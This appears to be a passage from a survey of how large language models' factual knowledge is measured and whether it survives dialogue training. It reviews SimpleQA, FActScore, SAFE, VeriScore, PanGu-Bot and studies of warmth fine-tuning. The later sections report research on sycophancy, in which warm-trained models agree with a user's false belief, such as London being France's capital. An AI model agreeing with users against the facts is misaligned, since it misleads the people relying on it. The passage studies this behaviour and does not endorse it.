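Many current tests use a language model as the grader, so that a correct answer in different words still counts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known one, OpenAI's SimpleQA. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid workers wrote questions with a single answer, and the researchers kept a question only if a second worker independently gave the same answer. To make the test hard, they also required at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models to be wrong.

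The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two grades. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One had two correct answers because it asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, and the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose sources conflicted, and questions whose source websites restricted AI companies' use of their pages. To find replies that the grader marked inconsistently, they had it mark the same reply ten times and read the cases where its marks varied most. Several kinds of reply are hard even for a person to mark.

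A reply can be true without answering the question. If a chatbot is asked where Oasis first played and replies "Oasis formed in Manchester", the reply contains no error but counts as not attempted.

A reply may also be true but at the wrong level of detail. The Obamas met in Chicago, at the law firm Sidley & Austin, so "where did they meet?" has more than one true answer. SimpleQA's questions therefore had to specify "which city" or "which company". For numbers, Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each reference answer. The 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour was 105 km long, for example, and the new grader accepts anything from 103 to 107 km. Small counts must be exact. If the answer is 120,000, "more than 50,000" counts as not attempted because it neither gives the number nor contradicts it.

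Outdated answers are a different problem, which SimpleQA avoids by including only questions whose answers don't change. For example, a question about a character's partner in a television series has to specify the season. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual tests, similarly covers who was the US president in 1995, not who is president now. This is fair to models trained at different times, but a high score doesn't show that a chatbot will name the current president. An outdated answer is wrong for the user, but it can still count as successful carry-over because the model has reproduced what its training text said.

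Some questions contain a mistake. One asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, and a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that the term had run until May 1950. The original grader had no clear way to score the correction. Haas and colleagues instructed it to judge only the part that answers the question and to ignore anything extra that doesn't contradict the reference. The Assam reply is then marked correct, but so would "the Boardwalk, in 1987" be if the question asked only where Oasis played their first gig, even though the year is wrong. A false premise can do more harm when the model accepts it. Asked why Oasis chose the Haçienda for their first gig, a chatbot might truthfully reply that it was one of the best-known clubs in the country, leaving the user with the false belief that the gig took place there.

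"I don't know" counts as not attempted, and hedging doesn't change the grade if the reply commits to an answer. For a question about Barack Obama's children, "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, while a reply that "it may be the case" that one is named James is incorrect. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one also counts as not attempted, so a model can't get credit by listing every possible answer.

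### Checking a long reply claim by claim

A three-paragraph history of Oasis may contain forty facts, and marking the whole thing right or wrong would be useless. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, instead scored the separate facts. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information. Other annotators looked for support for each fact in Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in reply $y$, its score is the share that Wikipedia supports:

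$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\text{Wikipedia supports } a].$$

The sentence "Oasis, a rock band from Manchester, played their first gig at the Haçienda in August 1991" has four atomic facts: Oasis are a rock band, they come from Manchester, their first gig was at the Haçienda, and it was in August 1991. Only the third is false, so the sentence scores 75%. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58.3%.

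People did this work at a cost of about $4 per biography, which is too expensive for routine testing. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, automates it and uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It was released with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. A language model splits the reply into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, turning "they played it there" into "Oasis played their first gig at the Haçienda". It drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query and reads the results, normally five times, before deciding whether they support the claim.

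Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that the splitting step was crude. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and it split a sentence calling Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Such padding can raise or lower a score for no good reason. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims about specific events or states. Three people who compared the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. VeriScore is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), where GPT-5 extracts and checks the claims.

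A bigger problem is that VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" both when search results contradict it and when they leave it undecided. A true but obscure fact about a support band can therefore count against a model as much as an invented one. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. The rest were undecided, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim.

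### Counting what a reply leaves out

The share of supported claims measures precision, which is easiest to raise by saying less. "Oasis are a rock band from Manchester" scores 100%, higher than the longer sentence that also gives a venue. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but doesn't explain how she became queen. FActScore also excludes prompts that the model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts.

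The remedy is to add recall, the share of the expected facts that the reply contains. For an open question nobody can list every fact that belongs in a good answer, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out, so SAFE and VeriScore settle for a target number, $K$. If a reply makes $C$ claims and evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

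with a score of zero if $S = 0$. With $K = 10$, a reply with two claims, both supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, and scores 0.33. A reply with nine supported claims out of twelve scores 0.82.

This does penalise short replies, but $K$ is rather arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the replies of all the models they compared, so adding a few models that write long replies could lower the other models' scores. Recall also doesn't depend on which facts a reply includes. Ten true statements about Oasis's record sales would get full recall even if the reply never mentioned the first gig.

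In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measure recall against a list of facts. They retrieve documents on the question, extract the facts, and have a language model rate each fact's relevance to the question and importance to the topic. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the reply covers, with more weight on the important ones. Suppose the list has three facts: the venue (weight 1), the band's home city (0.75) and the name of the support act (0.25). A reply that omits only the venue covers two of the three facts, but its weighted recall is 50%.

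Matching the list to the reply is hard because several sentences together may convey one expected fact. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that lists of separate facts also ignore order and grouping, so a history that mentioned every Oasis album in the wrong order might lose no points.

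### How far automatic judges agree with people

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had three people check 786 facts from biographies using the whole internet. FActScore's automatic version agreed with the majority on 70% of the facts, and SAFE agreed on 84%. FActScore did badly mainly because it consulted only one Wikipedia page per biography. For example, it rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page it consulted, on the actor Lanny Flaherty, doesn't mention this. The researchers' own method checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts it couldn't confirm there. It agreed with people on 89% of the facts and took 7 minutes per reply, compared with 29 minutes for SAFE.

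Harder material lowers the agreement somewhat. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on claims about research papers. Two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. SAFE agreed with them 81.8% of the time, and a new judge that reads whole documents agreed 87.9% of the time. The test included only about 120 claims, so the gap between the two automatic judges is about seven claims. Still, the paper's explanation for the gap is convincing. SAFE uses only the short snippets shown in search results, and the evidence may be in a table or footnote further down the page.

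An automatic judge can also get the average right while misjudging many individual claims. Min and colleagues reported that the best version of their automatic scorer came within two points of the human average for each of the three systems. But marking claims at random would give 50%, which is only 7.5 points off the human score for one of them, InstructGPT. When they used ChatGPT as the judge, it was better on single facts but often further off on average, because most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support, so they didn't cancel out. Averages from these judges are good enough for comparing models that differ a lot. Testing carry-over requires deciding whether a particular model stated a particular fact, and a short question with a known answer is safer for that.

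### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Even when every reply is marked correctly, the same replies can produce very different error rates. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 16. Model B gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 54.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 24/100 = 24% | 6/100 = 6% |
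| Wrong answers out of attempts | 24/84 = 29% | 6/46 = 13% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 24/40 = 60% | 6/60 = 10% |

Any of these could be called a "hallucination rate", and the AA-Omniscience test uses the name for the third. The measures can rank models differently. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong and 2 abstentions is wrong on only 8% of its attempts, which beats model B, but it scores 80% on the third measure because it answered wrongly on 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right.

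For long replies, the error rate may be the share of claims that are false, as in Fan and colleagues' work, or the share of replies with at least one false claim. A percentage means little unless the reader knows which was used. If ten replies contain ten claims each, and five of the replies have one false claim each, the error rate is 5% by the first method and 50% by the second.

SimpleQA's own summary score combines two of these counts. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct. With $c$ correct answers and $a$ attempts out of $N$ questions, this simplifies to

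$$F = \frac{2c}{N + a},$$

which gives model A 65% and model B 55%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score can reward guessing. If model B guessed on all 54 questions that it had declined and got a third of them right, its score would rise to 58%, while its wrong answers would go from 6 to 42. They suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead, but then somebody has to choose the penalty. If a wrong answer costs one point, model A wins by 36 to 34, and if it costs two, model B wins by 28 to 12.

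Real models differ this much on SimpleQA Verified, where Haas and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 34.4% of questions correctly and 62.6% incorrectly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly and declined the rest. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 34.9 to 28.3. On the table's third measure, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 95% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 20% for Claude Opus 4. The comparison may be slightly unfair to both models, because Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, an earlier Claude and an earlier Gemini had got wrong.

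Accuracy on the verified set has since risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported closed-book scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. With web search, GPT-5 had already scored 95.1% on the original SimpleQA, which is about the highest score possible when 3% of the questions are faulty.

The research group Epoch AI also runs the test, and in August 2026 it changed the prompt. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so their accuracy partly reflected how willing they were to answer. Epoch AI now adds the instruction "This is a guessing game, not a test" to each question, and abstentions have fallen from an average of 15% to under 1%. It retired the old scores and reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score. The new scores are a better measure of what the models know, though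 lucky guesses now count too. They are less useful for judging what a chatbot tells its users, because users seldom ask it to guess.

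## Experiments on whether training for dialogue keeps a model's knowledge

The most direct way to test whether knowledge carries over is to ask a model about the same facts before and after dialogue training. The early results look contradictory. In 2019, a small model seemed to lose up to half of what it could recall about the news, while in 2022, a Chinese model answered 50% more questions after dialogue training. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers questioned each model before the training.

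### Forgetting after fine-tuning on conversation

In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2019) pre-trained a network on 2.7 billion words of news by having it write each sentence of an article from the sentences before it. They then fine-tuned separate copies on everyday conversations, transcribed telephone calls or film scripts. During fine-tuning, the model quickly got worse at predicting news text. They pointed out that this need not matter, because the model was now meant for conversation, but they wanted to know whether it could still use what it had learned from the news.

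To find out, they took 365 popular search terms from 2016, such as "iPhone 7" and "Deadpool", each with a short description from Google. They prompted the pre-trained model in the style of a news article ("here's some news about Deadpool") and the dialogue models in the style of a user ("please tell me about Deadpool"). They used three prompts in each style and drew ten samples per prompt. They scored the samples against the descriptions with BLEU, which counts the runs of words that two texts share.

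On two-word sequences, the pre-trained model scored 0.347. The fine-tuned models scored 0.162 (everyday conversations), 0.187 (telephone calls) and 0.207 (film scripts). Models trained only on these dialogues, with no news, scored between 0.032 and 0.124. So the fine-tuned models had kept something from pre-training, but they scored 40–53% lower than the pre-trained model.

Much of that drop came from the change of prompt. In an appendix, He and colleagues also gave the pre-trained model the dialogue-style prompts, and its score fell to 0.245 before any fine-tuning. Against that baseline, fine-tuning still lowered the score considerably, by 16% for film scripts, 24% for telephone calls and 34% for everyday conversations. This comparison is fairer for a chatbot, because its users don't write in the style of news articles.

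A low BLEU score may not mean that the model lost facts, because BLEU measures word overlap with a reference text, not truth. Asked about Deadpool, a fine-tuned model replied that "it's a popular movie", which is true but shares almost no words with a description that names the actor Ryan Reynolds. The model may instead have picked up the brief, bland style of its training conversations. He et al. also found that the fine-tuned weights stayed very close to the pre-trained ones while the model's outputs changed a great deal. That fits a change of style better than a wholesale loss of knowledge, although a small change to the weights can also do real damage.

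Their remedy, which they called mix-review, was to keep some news in the training. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for failing to predict the actual text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dialogue}} + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre-training}},$$

where the mix ratio $r$ sets how much of the old text goes in and shrinks with each pass through the data. For 100,000 dialogue utterances, a ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9, the first pass includes 400,000 utterances of pre-training text and the second 360,000. With the dialogue-style prompts, scores rose to 0.261, 0.223 and 0.396. People who held eight-turn conversations about the search terms also rated the model's knowledge higher, at 3.40 on average compared with 2.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler remedy, which penalises weights for moving away from their pre-trained values, reached 3.18.

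Mixing seems mainly to have helped the model bring up news in reply to a conversational prompt, which is arguably what a chatbot needs. Another result in the appendix counts against the idea that mixing protects stored facts. When He and colleagues gave the film-script models the news-style prompts, the model with mixing scored 0.212 and the model without it 0.207. If mixing protected facts, its benefit should have appeared with these prompts too.

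Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later used the same idea in *GLM-Dialog*. They kept the original pre-training task as a side task while training a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters on social media conversations. They didn't test a version without the side task, so it's unknown how much knowledge it preserved. The finished model could also read search results. Human judges gave it a hallucination score of 0.107, compared with 0.293 for a version without search results or the second stage of training that taught the model to use them.

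### Fine-tuning on conversations full of facts

The conversations in the 2019 experiment contained few facts, so they gave a model little training in stating them. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues used conversations with many facts. They fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 and DialoGPT on Wizard of Wikipedia, but left out the Wikipedia passages that one speaker in each conversation had consulted, so the models could draw only on knowledge stored in their weights.

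The four judges rated each model's replies in 500 conversations on topics from the fine-tuning data and 500 on topics that were rare or absent in that data. Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number that stated facts. For comparison, the table includes DRD, an older system that read the Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Familiar topics: states facts | Correct | Accuracy when stating facts | New topics: states facts | Correct | Accuracy when stating facts |
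|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 33.2% | 21.0% | 63% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 54% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 74.6% | 42.6% | 57% | 68.8% | 36.0% | 52% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 77.4% | 47.6% | 61% | 74.6% | 41.4% | 55% |
| DRD, with documents | 67.8% | 50.4% | 74% | 64.2% | 42.0% | 65% |

On familiar topics, fine-tuning doubled the share of DialoGPT's replies that were correct, but only because the model stated facts more than twice as often. The share of these factual replies that were correct fell from 63% to 57%. That fall could be chance, since the 63% is based on only about 166 replies, but there is no sign that accuracy improved.

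Zhao and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models already had the knowledge, which is partly right. DialoGPT was trained for dialogue on Reddit, and its replies read like casual chat. If it had known only the facts it was already stating, the extra statements should have been mostly wrong, and accuracy should have collapsed. The fine-tuning data can't easily explain the extra correct replies either, because they rose just as much on new topics, from 13.8% to 36.0%.

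Every model was less accurate on new topics, probably because those topics were harder. DialoGPT without fine-tuning had never seen the training conversations, so it could not have memorised facts about the familiar topics from them, yet its accuracy fell by nine points, more than that of either fine-tuned model.

The fine-tuned models were good on common knowledge and poor on details such as dates, numbers and places. One gave the year of Elvis Presley's death as 1969 instead of 1977. Another wrote that he moved to Nashville in 1926 at the age of 14, though he was born in 1935. After a user mentioned the year 1494 in a conversation about the mathematician Luca Pacioli, the model replied that Pacioli had developed the concept of accounting in 1795. DRD did better on details because it could copy them from the passage. Removing the passages may have made the fine-tuned models worse on details,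 because training a model to imitate people who stated exact dates from a page it wasn't given is close to training it to guess.

This experiment also doesn't measure what fraction of GPT-2's facts carried over into conversation. Zhao and colleagues had no score for GPT-2 before fine-tuning, because it doesn't produce usable chat replies on its own. They did show that a dialogue model can state more of the knowledge it holds.

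### PanGu-Bot and its parent model

Mi and colleagues scored a pre-trained model and its dialogue-trained version on the same questions. They trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model, on dialogue to make PanGu-Bot, using versions with 350 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Crowdworkers collected test questions from online forums, with short answers that a schoolchild could give or look up. The questions covered six categories: nation, literature, geography, science, biology and aesthetics. They included what frog larvae are called, who invented the light bulb and, under aesthetics, how often the Olympics take place. The models used greedy decoding, and crowdworkers judged whether each answer was correct.

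| Model and prompt | 350 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, question alone | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| PanGu-α, question-and-answer prompt | 41.7% | 48.9% |
| PanGu-α, prompt with a passage from a search engine | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| PanGu-α, the same with three worked examples | 19.0% | 26.2% |
| PanGu-Bot, question alone | 73.8% | 73.8% |

Dialogue models that weren't built on a general language model did far worse. EVA scored 3.6%, its successor EVA2.0 scored 11.9%, and Baidu's PLATO scored 23.8%. Mi and colleagues could reach PLATO only through its public chat account and didn't control its settings. They concluded that PanGu-Bot "indeed inherits knowledge" from PanGu-α.

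PanGu-Bot's score was too high to come only from the facts the test found in PanGu-α, the model it was built on. Either the test missed many of PanGu-α's facts or the dialogue training added new ones, and probably both happened.

A question about the world's largest ocean shows how the test could miss a fact the model had learned. Given the question alone, the larger PanGu-α correctly answered the Pacific. Given the question-and-answer prompt, which raised its overall score, it answered "Earth". Given a passage that began by describing the Pacific as the largest ocean on Earth, it listed the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean. The weights were the same each time, and a passage can't remove knowledge from them, yet adding passages cut the larger model's accuracy from 48.9% to 25.0%. PanGu-α's scores evidently depended as much on how well it handled the prompt as on its knowledge. PanGu-Bot, which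 had been trained to answer questions, had no such difficulty.

About 25 million of the roughly 51 million dialogues in PanGu-Bot's training data were questions and answers, with 20.3 million from community question sites and 4.7 million from a children's collection that included short school-level questions. The test questions were also school-level questions from online forums. Mi and colleagues collected them separately but report no check for questions that appeared in both sets. They think the question-and-answer data helped PanGu-Bot use what it had learned from PanGu-α. The data could just as well have taught PanGu-Bot the answers, since 20 million questions from the web almost certainly include basic ones such as which ocean is the largest.

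EVA's low score doesn't rule this out, because EVA wasn't built on a general language model and mostly wasn't trained on this kind of data. The right control would be a model trained from scratch on PanGu-Bot's dialogues. Mi and colleagues built one, with 350 million parameters, but they compared it with PanGu-Bot only on whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. It did worse, so PanGu-Bot inherited something useful for conversation. If they had also given it the knowledge questions, a score near 74% would have meant that the facts came from the dialogues, while a score near EVA2.0's 12% would have meant that they came from PanGu-α.

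The same comparison included a version of PanGu-Bot that started from PanGu-α but separated the turns of a conversation with a different mark from the line break used in PanGu-α's pre-training. This version did worst, below even the model trained from scratch. A trivial mismatch in format was enough to cancel the benefit of pre-training, at least for the quality of replies, which is a good reason to distrust any before-and-after comparison in which the formats differ.

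The tie between the two sizes of PanGu-Bot also casts some doubt on the claim that it inherited PanGu-α's knowledge. The larger PanGu-α answered more questions correctly than the smaller one with either of the prompts that left out the passage, so the larger PanGu-Bot should have had an advantage. The test may have been too small to show one. Mi and colleagues don't give the number of questions, but it was probably 84. Eleven of the twelve different accuracy figures they report match a whole number of correct answers out of 84, rounded to one decimal place, and the twelfth, 48.9%, is a tenth of a point off. If there were 84 questions, both versions of PanGu-Bot answered 62 correctly, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. That margin could hide a modest advantage for the larger model, but it is too small to explain the gap between PanGu-Bot and PanGu-α, which is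 at least 21 questions, or 25 points.

School-level questions are an easy test of whether a model keeps its knowledge. A large body of text repeats the name of the largest ocean thousands of times. A model could keep all such facts through dialogue training but lose many that appeared only once or twice in its training text, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The experiment still shows that dialogue training needn't make a model worse at answering simple questions. How much of PanGu-Bot's 73.8% came from PanGu-α is unknown.

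### Why the same chatbot seemed accurate in conversation

PanGu-Bot got 26% of the knowledge questions wrong. But when people chatted with the larger version, they marked only 3.2% of its replies as containing false information. They held 80 conversations with it on subjects such as hobbies, travel and films, and rated each reply as they went. Each conversation had at least five replies, so 3.2% is about 13 false replies in 400.

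The two figures are compatible because most replies in a chat don't state a fact. When a user said they were in a really good mood, PanGu-Bot replied, "You're happy, I'm happy." Under the rating rules, a reply with no factual content counted as free of hallucination, just as a correct one did. If one reply in eight made a factual claim and 26% of those claims were wrong, about 3% of all replies would be false. The one-in-eight figure is a guess, but it seems plausible for conversations like these.

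EVA is a more extreme case. It got 96% of the knowledge questions wrong, but people marked only 5.7% of its chat replies as false. Judged only by its chat replies, EVA looks nearly as reliable as PanGu-Bot.

The way people rated the chats may also have affected the results. Mi and colleagues also had PanGu-Bot converse with itself, starting from prompts that included questions about geography and literature, and three annotators then read the transcripts. They marked 10.1% of the larger model's replies as false, three times the rate in its chats with people. The prompts called for more facts, and someone reading a transcript may also notice errors that a person in the middle of a conversation would miss or ignore. A low rate of false statements in casual chat is therefore very weak evidence of how much knowledge has carried over.

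### Training a model to sound warm

Dialogue training changes several things at once, including the text's format, subject matter and tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to isolate the effect of tone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took five models already trained for dialogue, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and fine-tuned them to sound warmer. For training data, they took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be friendlier and more empathetic, with the same content. In principle, training on these replies should change a model's tone without affecting its knowledge.

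They then compared each model with its warm version on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 prompts about conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The original models were wrong 4–35% of the time, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The effect was smallest on TriviaQA, which is the closest of the four to a plain test of recall. Ibrahim and colleagues' abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and seems to describe the worst combinations of model and prompt.

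The gap in error rates between warm and original models depended on what the user added to the question. It averaged 7.4 points with nothing added, widened to 11.9 when the user also expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed deference to the model. Ibrahim and colleagues also added false beliefs, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This raised the error rates of all the models, but it raised those of the warm models more, and the gap was 11 points. Agreeing with a user's stated belief whether or not it is true is known as sycophancy.

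They checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points. This is weak evidence that the facts were still in the weights, since a model can often recognise an answer that it would fail to produce.

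In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a terse, neutral style and fine-tuned three of the five models on them. These "cold" models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations alone didn't seem to cause the errors. However, the researchers acknowledge that terse replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth. The cold style also isn't a neutral baseline if it can lower error rates by 13 points.

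The evidence from this check became somewhat weaker between versions of the paper. In the first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), only two models had cold counterparts, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in around 90% of conditions. In the later version, which added GPT-4o, the figure was 79%. The title also changed from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy", which is closer to what the experiments support.

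### Whether warmth itself is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argued that a fair test also needs models fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on them, once with ChatGPT's replies as they stood and once with warm rewrites. If warmth causes the errors, the unaltered replies should do little harm. These are the TriviaQA scores:

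| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on the original replies | After training on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 7 points with either kind of reply. The results were similar on TruthfulQA and MedQA. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the multi-turn training conversations and the tests, which were single factual questions. On this explanation, the warm models lost accuracy because they had trained on a lot of conversation and very little factual question answering, much like the model He and colleagues fine-tuned on film scripts seven years earlier.

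The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning the models on 4,803 warm replies to prompts from the training portions of datasets matched to their tests. TriviaQA accuracy stayed the same for Llama and DeepSeek-R1 and fell by 3 points for Qwen3. So a model can learn a warm tone without losing many facts if its training includes questions like those it will face. This setting is more favourable than real use, because developers can't match their training data to everything users will ask.

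The reply doesn't refute the original finding. In two of the three models, training on warm rewrites lowered TriviaQA scores by 4 points more than training on the original replies did, though with 500 questions that difference could be chance. Shi and colleagues also marked TriviaQA by matching the answer's wording, so some of the apparent losses may be correct answers phrased more chattily. The earlier study used GPT-4o for marking, which should have avoided this problem. Shi and colleagues also trained only small models, on nearly ten times as many conversations, which may have caused more forgetting than Ibrahim and colleagues' training on 1,617. Settling the matter would require fine-tuning the larger models on the unaltered replies from those same 1,617 conversations.

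For carry-over, it matters more whether the warm models have lost the facts or merely fail to state them. The best evidence comes from instructing a model to be warm, because this doesn't change its weights. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the instruction that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to rewrite the replies, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, but any facts missing from its answers were still stored in the model. A different instruction, to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight they tried. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found losses from instructions alone, although these were smaller and less consistent than the losses from training. The effect also varies by model and task. The instruction that lowered GPT-4o-mini's score raised Llama's score on a set of maths problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long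 prompt led it to work step by step.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used instructions to make a model more or less sycophantic. The more sycophantic versions were less accurate when the user pressed them, but about as accurate as the others on general knowledge. Sycophancy also has causes besides a warm tone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the pressure towards it during training to the wording of the criteria a judge uses to score the model's replies. A chatbot trained to please could name the Boardwalk when asked a plain question about Oasis, then agree with a user who is sure it was the Haçienda.

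## Recalling stored facts better by reasoning and by reinforcement learning

Training can make a model worse at producing facts that are still in its weights. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, cut a model's TriviaQA score from 63.1% to 43.8%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed. If the facts are still there, reasoning before answering or a different kind of training might help the model recall them. How much either helps depends partly on how the model learned the fact.

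### Why a memorised fact can be out of reach

When a real chatbot answers a question correctly, it is hard to tell whether it learned the fact from an article or saw the same question during training. To remove this doubt, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people for *Physics of Language Models*. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with the facts always in the same order. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

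The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. When continuing the text, they got the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. Birth dates, which came straight after the name, reached 33%, and the other facts did much worse. A larger model that read the biographies 1,350 times failed too. What did help was giving the models several versions of each biography:

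| Biographies per person in pre-training | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li explained this by training a simple classifier to read the facts from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one version, the classifier could identify the employer nearly 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently learned to associate Meta with the combination of birth date, university and subject rather than with Anya, so a question containing only her name did little to help it recall her employer. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, the classifier could identify all six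 facts before the biography had stated any of them.

A model that had seen only one version of a biography would pass the storage test of Calderon and colleagues, because it could continue the text correctly. Yet none of the fine-tuning that Allen-Zhu and Li tried made such a model answer questions well, so at least some recall failures have to be fixed in pre-training. For example, if the same few sentences precede every mention of the Boardwalk, a model might recite the passage perfectly and never be able to answer a question about the gig.

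Real models probably do better than this, because varied text about some people also improves recall of facts about others. When the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The extra text had to be similar in form, and a general collection of encyclopedia articles and books didn't help. Including questions and answers in pre-training also worked, with 86.6% accuracy from one biography per person, but the questions made up 80% of the training mix, which would be impractical for a real model. In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models scored virtually 0% when asked to identify a person from the facts, even when they had stored those facts perfectly.

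There is good evidence that real models also store many facts that they fail to recall without help. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and had them complete it. Depending on the model, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Some of these corrections could be guesses, since a model given "Board" might produce "Boardwalk" just because it is a common word. But the models continued correct openings more confidently than wrong ones of the same type and prior probability, so many of the answers seem to have come from stored knowledge. The models could also answer most of the corrected questions by reasoning, without any cue.

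### Thinking about a question that needs no deduction

Thinking can help a model recall facts, such as where Oasis first played, even though they can't be worked out in steps like a maths problem. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from obscure pages and by 11 points for facts from popular ones.

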